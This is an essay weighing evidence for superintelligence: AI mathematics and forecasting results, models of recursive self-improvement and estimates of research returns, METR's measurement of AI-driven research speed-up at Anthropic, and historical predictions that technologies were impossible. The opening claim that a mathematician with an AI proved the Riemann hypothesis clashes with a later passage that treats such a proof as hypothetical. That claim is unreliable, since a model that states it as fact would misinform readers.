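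These proofs didn't exist before, so no model could have memorised them, and confident prose has no effect on a proof checker. Contamination therefore can't explain the results in mathematics. The results also refute a strict ceiling at human level, which would have ruled out even one such success. One mathematician with an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, which other mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for 167 years. We hear less about the open problems on which AI systems failed, so these successes don't show how often such attempts work.

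A weaker form of the abstraction barrier may still exist. People posed both problems using concepts that people had invented, so AI systems could be superhuman at solving such problems and still be poor at thinking of new ones worth solving.

### Forecasting contests

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to level off near trained people's performance in some tasks, because those people are already close to the best performance possible and the remaining errors are due to chance. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

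Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out, an event has a 70% chance of happening. Someone who forecasts 60% will score 0.22 on average, and a superintelligence that forecasts 70% will score 0.21. The difference is tiny because almost all of the error comes from chance.

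This argument depends on how much anyone could find out. If a better forecaster could discover evidence that justified a 95% probability for the event, the expected score would fall below 0.05. Some of what looks like chance may be information people have missed, and nobody knows how much.

Contests run by the forecasting platform Metaculus test the prediction fairly directly. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AFP reported that no AI had won it before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* describes a separate comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

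So far the results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but they also fit the view that AI is about to surpass people. Both views predict that the bots would catch up and differ only on what happens next. If the bots improve at other tasks for several more years but remain level with professionals at this one, chance will look like the real limit. That limit would also apply to a superintelligence. If many important tasks were like this, no system could *far* exceed people at virtually all of them, except in speed and cost.

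### From some fields to all

The best models also make mistakes that hardly any person would. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people, developed from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of each question. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will answer the same question correctly five times in a row about 86% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

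The questions started from known failures, so models fail on them more often than on simple tasks in general. But superintelligence requires an AI to surpass people at virtually everything, so its weakest abilities matter more than its average ability. Even in a field where AI is superhuman, a weakness can stay hidden for years. In 2023, the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games by exploiting a blind spot that another program had found, the Financial Times reported.

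A model's ability in one field predicts its ability in others to some extent. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings. So a model that does better than other models at mathematics will probably do better at other tasks too. But the correlations compare models with each other, not with people, so the model that is best at both mathematics and interpreting images could still interpret images worse than a child does.

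The unevenness also has a systematic cause, since AI has advanced furthest in fields where a computer can check answers during reinforcement learning. In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR tested work that a computer cannot check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks are a small sample, and judges can disagree about what is useful, but this explanation would predict both failures.

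Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement among researchers that today's methods are not enough even for AGI. They consider continued learning after training one of the missing abilities, and it matters most in work where each situation is new.

Mathematical results do little to show whether AI will surpass people in every field as it improves, or only in fields where a computer can check the answers. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be about equally probable in either case, although it would disprove the claim that AI levels off near human performance in every field. Success at work that only experienced people can judge, often only years later, would distinguish between the two possibilities much better.

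## Evidence on whether AI can speed up its own development

If shortages of electricity, chips or money slowed the growth in computing, better software could still improve AI. People used to do all the research behind that software, so it advanced only as fast as companies could hire. Recursive improvement, in which AI contributes to the research that produces better AI, could ease that limit, since a company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow. If the effect were strong enough, progress could accelerate even if the number of chips stayed fixed. Some US legislators are alarmed enough by this prospect to want to ban it.

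### The intelligence-explosion argument

I. J. Good made the argument in 1965, in roughly these steps:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself, since people designed it.
4. Each new machine can do the same, so an "intelligence explosion" will leave human intelligence far behind.

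I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that it may not if ideas get harder to find or something other than intelligence becomes the bottleneck. The weak point is step 4. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one 5% better, then 2.5%, with each gain half the one before. The improvements never stop, but no machine is more than about 21% better than the first.

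David Chalmers's version of 2010 makes the missing assumption explicit:

1. People will build human-level AI.
2. They will be able to extend the method that produced it, and so build AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.
4. Each generation can therefore improve on itself by at least as large a ratio as the one before, and enough generations will lead to superintelligence.

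Premise 2 is not trivial. Chalmers observes that having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to extend that method to produce much more. Software that developers already improve every year is a better candidate for extension. Premise 3 rules out the series in which each improvement is smaller than the last. If every generation is 10% better than the one before, the fiftieth improvement produces a machine about 117 times as good as the first.

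The philosopher David Thorstad objected in 2024 that sustained acceleration is a strong assumption and that its defenders had given little support for it. He argued that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow step can hold back a whole process, and that exponential growth in computing has often produced only steady gains in performance, for instance at chess. Genewein and colleagues agree that the assumption is strong. They write that growth in finite natural systems usually slows into an S-shaped curve, though nobody knows where the slowdown would begin for AI research.

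Thorstad is right about the burden of proof, since neither Good nor Chalmers measured anything. But superintelligence doesn't require progress to accelerate, because steady progress would also produce it if it lasted long enough, and slowing progress might too.

### The simplest model

Suppose the stock of chips stays fixed and AI does all the research. Let R be the total research done so far and A the efficiency of AI software. The returns to research, r, are the number of times A doubles for each doubling of R, so A grows in proportion to Rʳ. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research therefore proceeds at a speed proportional to A:

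dR/dt = k × Rʳ

Here k is a constant. Each doubling of R requires twice as much new research as the last, but the AI researchers work 2ʳ times as fast, so the doubling takes 2/2ʳ, or 2^(1−r), times as long. At r = 1.2 that is 0.87 times as long, so progress accelerates. At r = 0.7 it is 1.23 times as long, so progress slows. At r = 1 every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth.

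If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings go as follows.

| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten | Gain in efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 6.5 years | 30 years | 128-fold |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | 1,024-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.29 years | 5.8 years | 4,096-fold |

At r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. This is impossible, because no program can be infinitely efficient. A model by Davidson and Houlden of the research group Forethought includes a limit on how far software can improve. An r above 1 would make progress accelerate until it approached that limit, but the limit could still fall short of superintelligence.

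In the top row, r is 0.7 and no explosion occurs, but software still improves 128-fold in thirty years, about as much as twelve years of better chips would provide at the past rate. This row matters just as much for the conditional claim, because slow returns would delay superintelligence without ruling it out.

### Estimates of r

No company has run its research on AI alone, so economists infer r from the history of human research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools several estimates and concludes that AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the natural logarithms of these figures (0.92/0.86) gives an r of 1.07.

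Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), gives a range of 1 to 4. Tadepalli compares this range with several other estimates, including one by Ege Erdil and colleagues, based on computer chess, and two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Evidence | Estimate by | Central r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
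| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Mainly language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include values above and below 1. The estimates also depend on which inputs are counted. Tadepalli counts only staff, although researchers had far more chips to work with each year. Cunningham and colleagues count both staff and chips, and assume that inputs and efficiency have each tripled every year, which makes r exactly 1. If inputs tripled every year but efficiency grew only at Tadepalli's rate, r would be 0.84.

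Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, if each idea is valuable enough. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found falling research productivity in farming and medicine. But an 18-fold increase in effort is only about four doublings, and chip density doubled about twenty times over the same four decades. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of density, an r of roughly 5. Chip companies couldn't turn denser chips into more chip designers, but AI companies may be able to turn more efficient software into more automated researchers.

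A more serious problem is that many algorithmic gains depend on ever larger training runs. One of Tadepalli's sources accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only a 2.6-fold gain, or about 9% a year, was independent of scale. Dividing that annual rate by the growth in staff would give an r of about 0.1. This is probably too pessimistic, because a company whose stock of chips stopped growing would still have an enormous number of them and could look for techniques that work well at that scale. But it shows how far r could fall without more hardware.

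The simple model also assumes that AI already does all the research. Tadepalli drops this assumption, partly because it treats quantity as a perfect substitute for quality, implying for example that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, people still do some of the tasks, and abundant AI work only partly makes up for a shortage of human work. Acceleration then requires AI to become cheaper to run fast enough and to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough.

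Tadepalli estimates how fast AI will take over research tasks from the growth of METR's time horizons and how long those tasks take people. On these figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, AI became cheaper fast enough for an explosion in 56%, took over tasks fast enough in 85%, and met both conditions in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. The result depends mainly on how fast efficiency grows. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest growth produced one.

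### Whether experiments need ever more computing

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing that researchers use for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked whether more thinking can replace that computing. A researcher with few chips might learn as much as one with many by choosing experiments more carefully, or researchers may have to test an idea to find out whether it works.

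The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily companies replace one input with another as prices change. If σ is above 1, adding many AI systems doing research can make up for scarce computing. If it is below 1, scarce computing eventually limits research however many of these systems there are. Whitfill and Wu show that, in that case, progress can accelerate on a fixed supply of chips only if ideas become easier to find, which they consider implausible.

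One dataset contains 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ (a measure of how easily research labour can substitute for computing) of 2.58, which favours an intelligence explosion. But the biggest models also grew enormously in those years. If researchers need to run experiments close to the size of the biggest model, the relevant price is that of one such experiment, which rose faster than wages. On this assumption, the same data give a σ of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero means that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

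Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to ease the shortage by reducing the computing power each experiment needs, so that the same chips can run more experiments. This works if the experiments stay the same size. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, however, the chips can run no more near-frontier experiments than before, because better algorithms improve the main training run and the experiments equally. The dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments can reveal what works in large models. Researchers learn a lot from small experiments, but these experiments miss the techniques that help mostly at large scale.

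The data don't show which of the two models is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training every year, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. They admit that if this assumption is wrong, the second estimate could be badly wrong. The assumption may well be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, although the categories may not match. They suggest giving research teams randomly assigned amounts of labour and computing, an expensive experiment that no company has reported running.

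If experiments must grow in scale along with the largest models, recursive improvement can't make up for a slowdown in hardware progress, because it would also depend on better hardware.

### Developer trials and surveys

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

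That result is out of date because the tools have changed so much. METR (2026) reported that a growing number of developers refused to take part in a later trial because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who expected AI to help them most were presumably the most likely to refuse. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and could no longer time tasks reliably because some developers ran several AI agents at once. It concluded that the data probably understated the benefit of AI. In its February progress report, METR wrote that newer models do speed developers up, but that this kind of trial had become unreliable.

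Surveys avoid the refusals but depend on people's own impressions. In May, METR (2026) found that technical workers typically thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and tripled their speed. They recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025. Around that time, programmers in the trial were slower with AI but felt faster, so the size of the gains reported in the survey deserves little trust. The rise between 2025 and 2026 is more believable, since a constant tendency to exaggerate wouldn't produce it.

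### Research inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence comes from companies that build AI. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it took, and had its own models rate how far AI had automated it. The company published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check whether the ratings were too generous.

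The rapid rise may exaggerate how much Claude has improved. If Claude improves gradually at many similar tasks, it could go from assisting to leading in many of them within a few months. A 26% share also doesn't imply much acceleration. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 74% at their old speed, the whole would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast.

The amount of code written is an even looser measure. Engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company's October securities filing put the third-quarter figure at over 45 times the 2024 level. In a LessWrong post, Kwa, a METR researcher, considered a case where coding used to take half of everyone's time, every result needs a fixed amount of code, and other work is a strict bottleneck. Even instant coding could then only double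 the number of results. An increase of eight times or more suggests that engineers now write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, some of it for ideas that turn out to be useless. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

Productivity gains reported in staff surveys also may not speed up overall progress by the same amount. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic thought that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research guesses instead, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that making every employee five times as fast would be enough. Such surveys are poor evidence in any case. METR (2026) reviewed how Anthropic had used an earlier one and objected to the small sample, the coarse questions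 and the way the company had framed them.

Measuring progress itself is better. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that they compared how fast scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index grew before and after October 2025. Scores grew 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies gave 1.4.

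*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing doesn't explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. The 80% is a guess, and outsiders can't examine the reasons for it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Globaia reports that METR also found that AI mainly assists researchers and cannot yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

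This is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research at one company, though by far less than the growth in code might suggest. The acceleration of pretraining loss at OpenAI also suggests that AI is speeding up research, although catching up probably explains part of it. Neither result shows that r is above 1, because progress would speed up for a while even at r = 0.7 as AI took over a growing share of the work. Other inputs also grew. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research computing that went to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

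Cunningham and colleagues propose a more direct test. They estimate that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes about 15% more effective compute. If r equals 1, a lasting 15% rise in research effort eventually makes software 15% more efficient. So if a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by 15%, that is enough to gain the next point, and progress can sustain itself with no new chips or staff. The score rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if the fourfold gain in productivity is real, it works out to only about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), which is below the 15% needed.

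On that estimate, the loop was too weak to sustain itself. The true figure was probably lower, because staff tend to overstate their gains and labour is only one input to research. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last ten points, the figure would be 15% a point, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the figure has been rising, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement "not inevitable".

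### Improvements that nobody can check

An AI that improves AI needs a way to identify which of its changes are improvements. This is easy when a computer can measure the result within minutes, as when the task is to make code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on such optimisation problems, but seldom succeed at complex debugging.

Generating more ideas helps less when the tests of those ideas are unreliable. Suppose AI researchers propose 1,000 changes, of which 10 would make a model better at running a company, and a quick test passes 90% of the good changes and 5% of the others. It will pass 9 good changes and about 50 useless ones. Ten times as many proposals would produce ten times as many of each, and the developers would still have to tell them apart. A better test might require training a large model and watching it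 work for months, and adding more AI researchers would not shorten that time.

Improvement could therefore be rapid wherever results are easy to check and then stall, in what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose a system depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing, the total would only halve. The researchers also think it possible that AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms, mathematics and programming while its ability at less measurable work hardly changes. That would be an acceleration, but it wouldn't produce a system that exceeds people at virtually everything.

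METR's assessment doesn't show whether AI is speeding up its own development, because the doubling it found applies to well-specified tasks. The few signs from harder tasks are mixed. The models failed to design useful new tests for METR, which is discouraging because a self-improvement loop would need good tests most. But Anthropic also compared its models' choices about how to proceed in AI research with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models.

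This kind of stall might not be permanent. People could keep judging the results that machines can't check, and progress would continue at closer to the speed of human judgement. An AI that was only good at measurable research might also discover a general method of learning from very few examples, which would help in the fields where reliable feedback is scarce.

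## Past predictions that a technology was impossible

People who expect superintelligence often answer doubters with a list of experts who called some technology impossible shortly before somebody built it. The implied argument is that such experts are usually wrong, so anyone who says superintelligence is impossible is probably wrong too. This argument works only if the quotations are genuine and the experts are typical of those who call a technology impossible.

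### Four famous denials

In September 1834 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in *Cours de philosophie positive* that we could hope to learn the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the stars, but could never by any means study their chemical composition. He reasoned that we can observe the stars only by sight. Chemists of the time identified a substance by heating, dissolving and weighing it, which nobody could do to a star.

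The premise was true, but light carries more information than Comte supposed. Each element in a hot gas emits light at its own characteristic wavelengths. In a cooler gas, the element absorbs the same wavelengths from light passing through, leaving dark lines in the spectrum. Joseph Fraunhofer had already published such lines for the Sun and a few bright stars, but Hearnshaw (2010), in *Auguste Comte's Blunder*, writes that Comte had evidently not read him. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff matched two of the solar lines to sodium. In 1864 William Huggins and William Miller reported nine elements in the star Aldebaran, but they were wrong about four. Measuring how much of each element a star contains took far longer because it required quantum theory.

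Comte knew that such limits are hard to draw. He observed that someone who accepts that astronomers can measure the distance to a planet may still deny that they can weigh it. He advised suspending judgement wherever it was unclear whether visual observation could settle a question. The University of Seville's *Comte and Hilbert* attributes his error to a belief that science was nearly finished, but his argument was about the senses, and he was too sure about what people could learn by sight.

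In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), the astronomer Simon Newcomb predicted that the first successful flying machine would be the work of a watchmaker and carry nothing heavier than an insect. Doubling every dimension of a machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so Newcomb concluded that large machines would struggle to support themselves. In an article of 22 October 1903, quoted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), he added that a pilot who slowed down would fall, and asked, "How is he ever going to stop?" Orville and Wilbur Wright flew eight weeks later, on 17 December.

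The scaling law was correct, but lift also grows with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can support itself by flying √2 (about 1.4) times as fast. If drag stays the same fraction of weight, it needs about 1.4 times as much power per kilogram. That requires a better engine but doesn't rule out flight. Newcomb's argument left out the effect of speed, even though his article, as he reprinted it in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (Newcomb, 1906), explains that a slightly tilted plane will bear any required weight if it moves fast enough. He also conceded to the inventor Alexander Graham Bell that the law applies only when comparing machines of the same design.

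Newcomb worried about stopping because he imagined a small wing, ten feet square, moving at a few hundred feet a second. The Wrights' aeroplane had about five times that wing area and flew much more slowly. Orville's telegram home, which opens *The Achievement of Flight*, gives an average airspeed of 31 miles an hour against a 21-mile-an-hour wind, so the aeroplane moved over the ground at about ten miles an hour. Other people had already answered parts of the argument. Otto Lilienthal made some 2,000 glides in the 1890s and landed safely from nearly all of them. In 1896, Samuel Langley flew an unmanned steam-powered model, weighing about 11 kilograms, more than half a mile.

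Newcomb limited his claim to known materials, machines and forces, and accepted that a substance a hundred times as strong as steel might change his conclusion. The Wright brothers flew without any such discovery, in an aircraft built from spruce, muslin and wire and powered by a petrol engine.

The physicist Ernest Rutherford had a better argument against atomic power. On 11 September 1933, speaking about experiments that split atoms, he said that anyone who looked for a source of power in them "was talking moonshine", according to a *Times* report reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011). The experimenters fired protons and other charged particles at a target, but only about one in a million hit a nucleus, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. *Nature*'s account of the meeting, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), mentions an apparatus that gave each proton 700,000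 electronvolts of energy. A proton that splits a lithium nucleus releases about 17 million electronvolts, nearly 25 times as much. But accelerating a million protons for each hit would take about 40,000 times as much energy as the hit released.

This calculation assumed that every reaction needs a newly accelerated particle. The physicist Leo Szilard, then in London, read about the speech and thought of a way to avoid the need for acceleration. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If atoms of some element each released two neutrons whenever they absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more, and 80 doublings would reach about 10²⁴ atoms, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

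Szilard knew of no element that could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. On the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein shows that Szilard's 1934 patent relied on particles nobody had observed and on a beryllium reaction that would have absorbed energy. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable to dismiss the idea until fission was discovered in late 1938. The first chain reaction ran on 2 December 1942, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*. Rutherford may also have expected more from atomic energy than he admitted. Backreaction reports the historian John Jenkin's view that Rutherford deliberately played it down because he feared a new weapon. If so, his famous dismissal of atomic energy is not evidence of poor foresight.

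A forecaster can also sound dismissive of an event without thinking it impossible, and may even give it a substantial probability. Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" to the idea of a chain reaction, but when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi called it a remote possibility and put it at 10%, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

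The astronomer Richard Woolley objected to space travel because of its cost, not its physics. Time's *Utter Bilge?* reported that when he arrived in London in January 1956 to become Astronomer Royal, he called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" because he thought nobody would ever put up enough money. Pharos (1956), a columnist in *The Spectator*, thought he deserved a medal. According to a letter in Times Higher Education, Woolley knew of the plans to launch small satellites and said that going to the Moon would cost as much as a major war.

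Woolley was about right on the price. In the money of the day, the Apollo programme cost the United States roughly $26 billion, and the Korean War roughly $30 billion. His mistake was to assume that no government would pay. Rivalry with the Soviet Union led the United States to commit to doing so within six years. He would have been denying the third of the four links from physics to superintelligence, that people can afford it.

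### Misquotations

Popular lists often get the words or the speaker wrong. Today in Science History's *Sir Harold Spencer Jones Quotes* reports that Woolley's predecessor said "Space travel is bunk" two weeks before Sputnik's launch in 1957. According to the letter in Times Higher Education, this is a garbled version of what Woolley said in 1956.

In 1896 the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". He was replying to Baden-Powell, who was trying to rebuild the Aeronautical Society, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity. In that sentence Kelvin expressed disbelief but gave no argument that such flight was impossible. MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics, also quotes him as declaring in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, but Today in Science History marks that line as a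 misquotation with "no known authentic source".

Lists of past predictions may repeat false quotations even when they correct others. Scientific American's *Use It Better* notes that there is no evidence Bill Gates ever said 640K of memory should be enough for anybody. But it also quotes Thomas Watson of IBM predicting a world market for five computers, a remark nobody has traced to him either.

### Denials about AI

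In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel published what he called a demonstration that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. Readers know that "pen" here means a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, but dictionaries and grammars don't contain that fact. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer choose the right meaning. He argued that the machine would need a universal encyclopaedia, which he thought hopeless because the facts people know are in a sense infinite in number.

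Bar-Hillel was right that good translation requires knowledge of the world, and for about fifty years nobody managed to give computers enough of it. But he assumed people would have to write the facts down and program the inferences. Language models learn such facts from text instead, and current models translate his sentence correctly.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He argued that good chess players notice which part of the board matters and examine a few possibilities there, while a program that tries every sequence of moves soon faces more than it can handle. Dreyfus also remarked that chess programs played badly, and his critics were delighted when the program Mac Hack beat him in 1967. He replied that he had been describing the programs of 1965, which is a fair defence of that remark. But he had also treated the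 human way of playing as necessary for real progress, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining up to 200 million positions a second.

Dreyfus argued more broadly in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human understanding depends on having a body and on practical know-how that nobody can state as rules. Systems built from explicit rules disappointed, much as he expected, and systems that learn from examples overtook them. His claim about the body has held up less well, since models trained mostly on text now do a great deal of intellectual work.

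After Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer beat people at Go. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves and a Go player about 200. Looking six moves ahead means checking about 1.8 billion sequences in chess and 64 trillion in Go. A computer checking 200 million sequences a second would need nine seconds for chess and nearly four days for Go.

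AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 19 years after Hut made his estimate. It had learnt from games which moves looked promising and which positions were good, so it searched far fewer positions than Deep Blue had. Dreyfus had described good players as doing something fairly close to this. Hut's estimate was reasonable for a machine that searched as Deep Blue did, but the search method changed as well as the speed of computers.

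### Denials that held

In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines or solutions to three ancient problems of geometry: squaring the circle, trisecting the angle and doubling the cube. The Academy had no proof that any of these was impossible and relied mainly on a long record of failed attempts, but it was right about all four. Physicists established the conservation of energy, which rules out perpetual motion, in the 1840s. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that trisecting the angle and doubling the cube were impossible, and Ferdinand von Lindemann did the same for squaring the circle in 1882. Newcomb also relied on a record of failed attempts, and even suggested that flight might turn out to be like squaring the circle.

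The later proofs are much stronger evidence because they cover methods that nobody has tried. Starting from a length of 1, an unmarked ruler and compass can construct only lengths obtained by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. A square with the same area as a circle of radius 1 has sides of length √π. Lindemann proved that π is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, so no combination of those operations can produce π or √π.

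Turing's result about programs is equally general. Suppose a program H could determine, for any program, whether it would eventually stop. Somebody could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite, running forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". Either output would be wrong, so H can't exist.

The case against perpetual motion is slightly different because conservation of energy is a law of physics, not a theorem, so new measurements could in principle overturn it. But it has survived every test since the 1840s, and a machine that did useful work forever without a source of energy would violate it, whatever its design.

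Even a proof of impossibility can rule out less than it seems to. It is impossible to trisect every angle with only a compass and an unmarked ruler, but Archimedes did it with a ruler that had two marks on it. Similarly, no tool can determine for every program whether it will stop, but programmers have tools that can prove that many programs will.

### A limit that held and a conclusion that failed

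In 1873 the physicist Ernst Abbe worked out how fine a detail a microscope can show. It can't separate two points that are closer together than

d = λ / (2n sin θ)

Here λ is the wavelength, n is the refractive index of the material between the specimen and the lens, and θ is half the angle of the cone of light that the lens collects. For green light of 550 nanometres and a very good lens, with n sin θ at 1.4, the limit is about 200 nanometres. A typical protein is a few nanometres across. In the same 1901 article on flight, Newcomb wrote that the nature of light limits the microscope and that nobody would ever see a molecule.

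Engineers developed electron microscopes in the 1930s. These could resolve details smaller than 200 nanometres because they used electrons, which had a much shorter wavelength than light. Eric Betzig, Stefan Hell and William Moerner shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work that later made this possible with visible light.

Abbe's limit applies when neighbouring points shine at the same time. In Betzig's method, researchers attach fluorescent molecules to the specimen and make only a few, spaced far apart, shine at once. Each still appears as a blur some 200 nanometres wide, but a computer can locate its centre much more precisely. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of photons detected, so if one photon locates a molecule to within 100 nanometres, 400 photons locate it to within about 5. The researchers build up a picture by repeating this with other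 molecules. Hell instead used a second, ring-shaped laser beam to switch off the fluorescence everywhere except at the centre of the illuminated spot.

Both methods are consistent with Abbe's law. But anyone who used the law in 1873 to predict that a visible-light microscope would never show details of 20 nanometres was wrong, because that prediction also assumed that neighbouring molecules would always emit light at the same time.

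### Laws and known methods

If an established law rules out a technology, it rules out every method that meets the law's conditions, including methods nobody has invented. A judgement that no known method works can turn out wrong as soon as somebody finds a new one. Rutherford's calculation and the denials about translation and Go were all of this second kind, although the word "moonshine" made Rutherford's sound like the first.

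People can misapply a law when they cite it to show that a technology is impossible. In 1920 *The New York Times* mocked the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard for thinking a rocket could work in a vacuum, where the paper said it would have nothing to push against. A rocket pushes against its own exhaust, and the paper printed a correction, quoted by Motherboard, in July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon. Some predicted limits rest on fitted curves rather than laws. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at about 72%. Fisher and Severini give the current US figure as about 92%, though they add that Modis had called the forecast notional.

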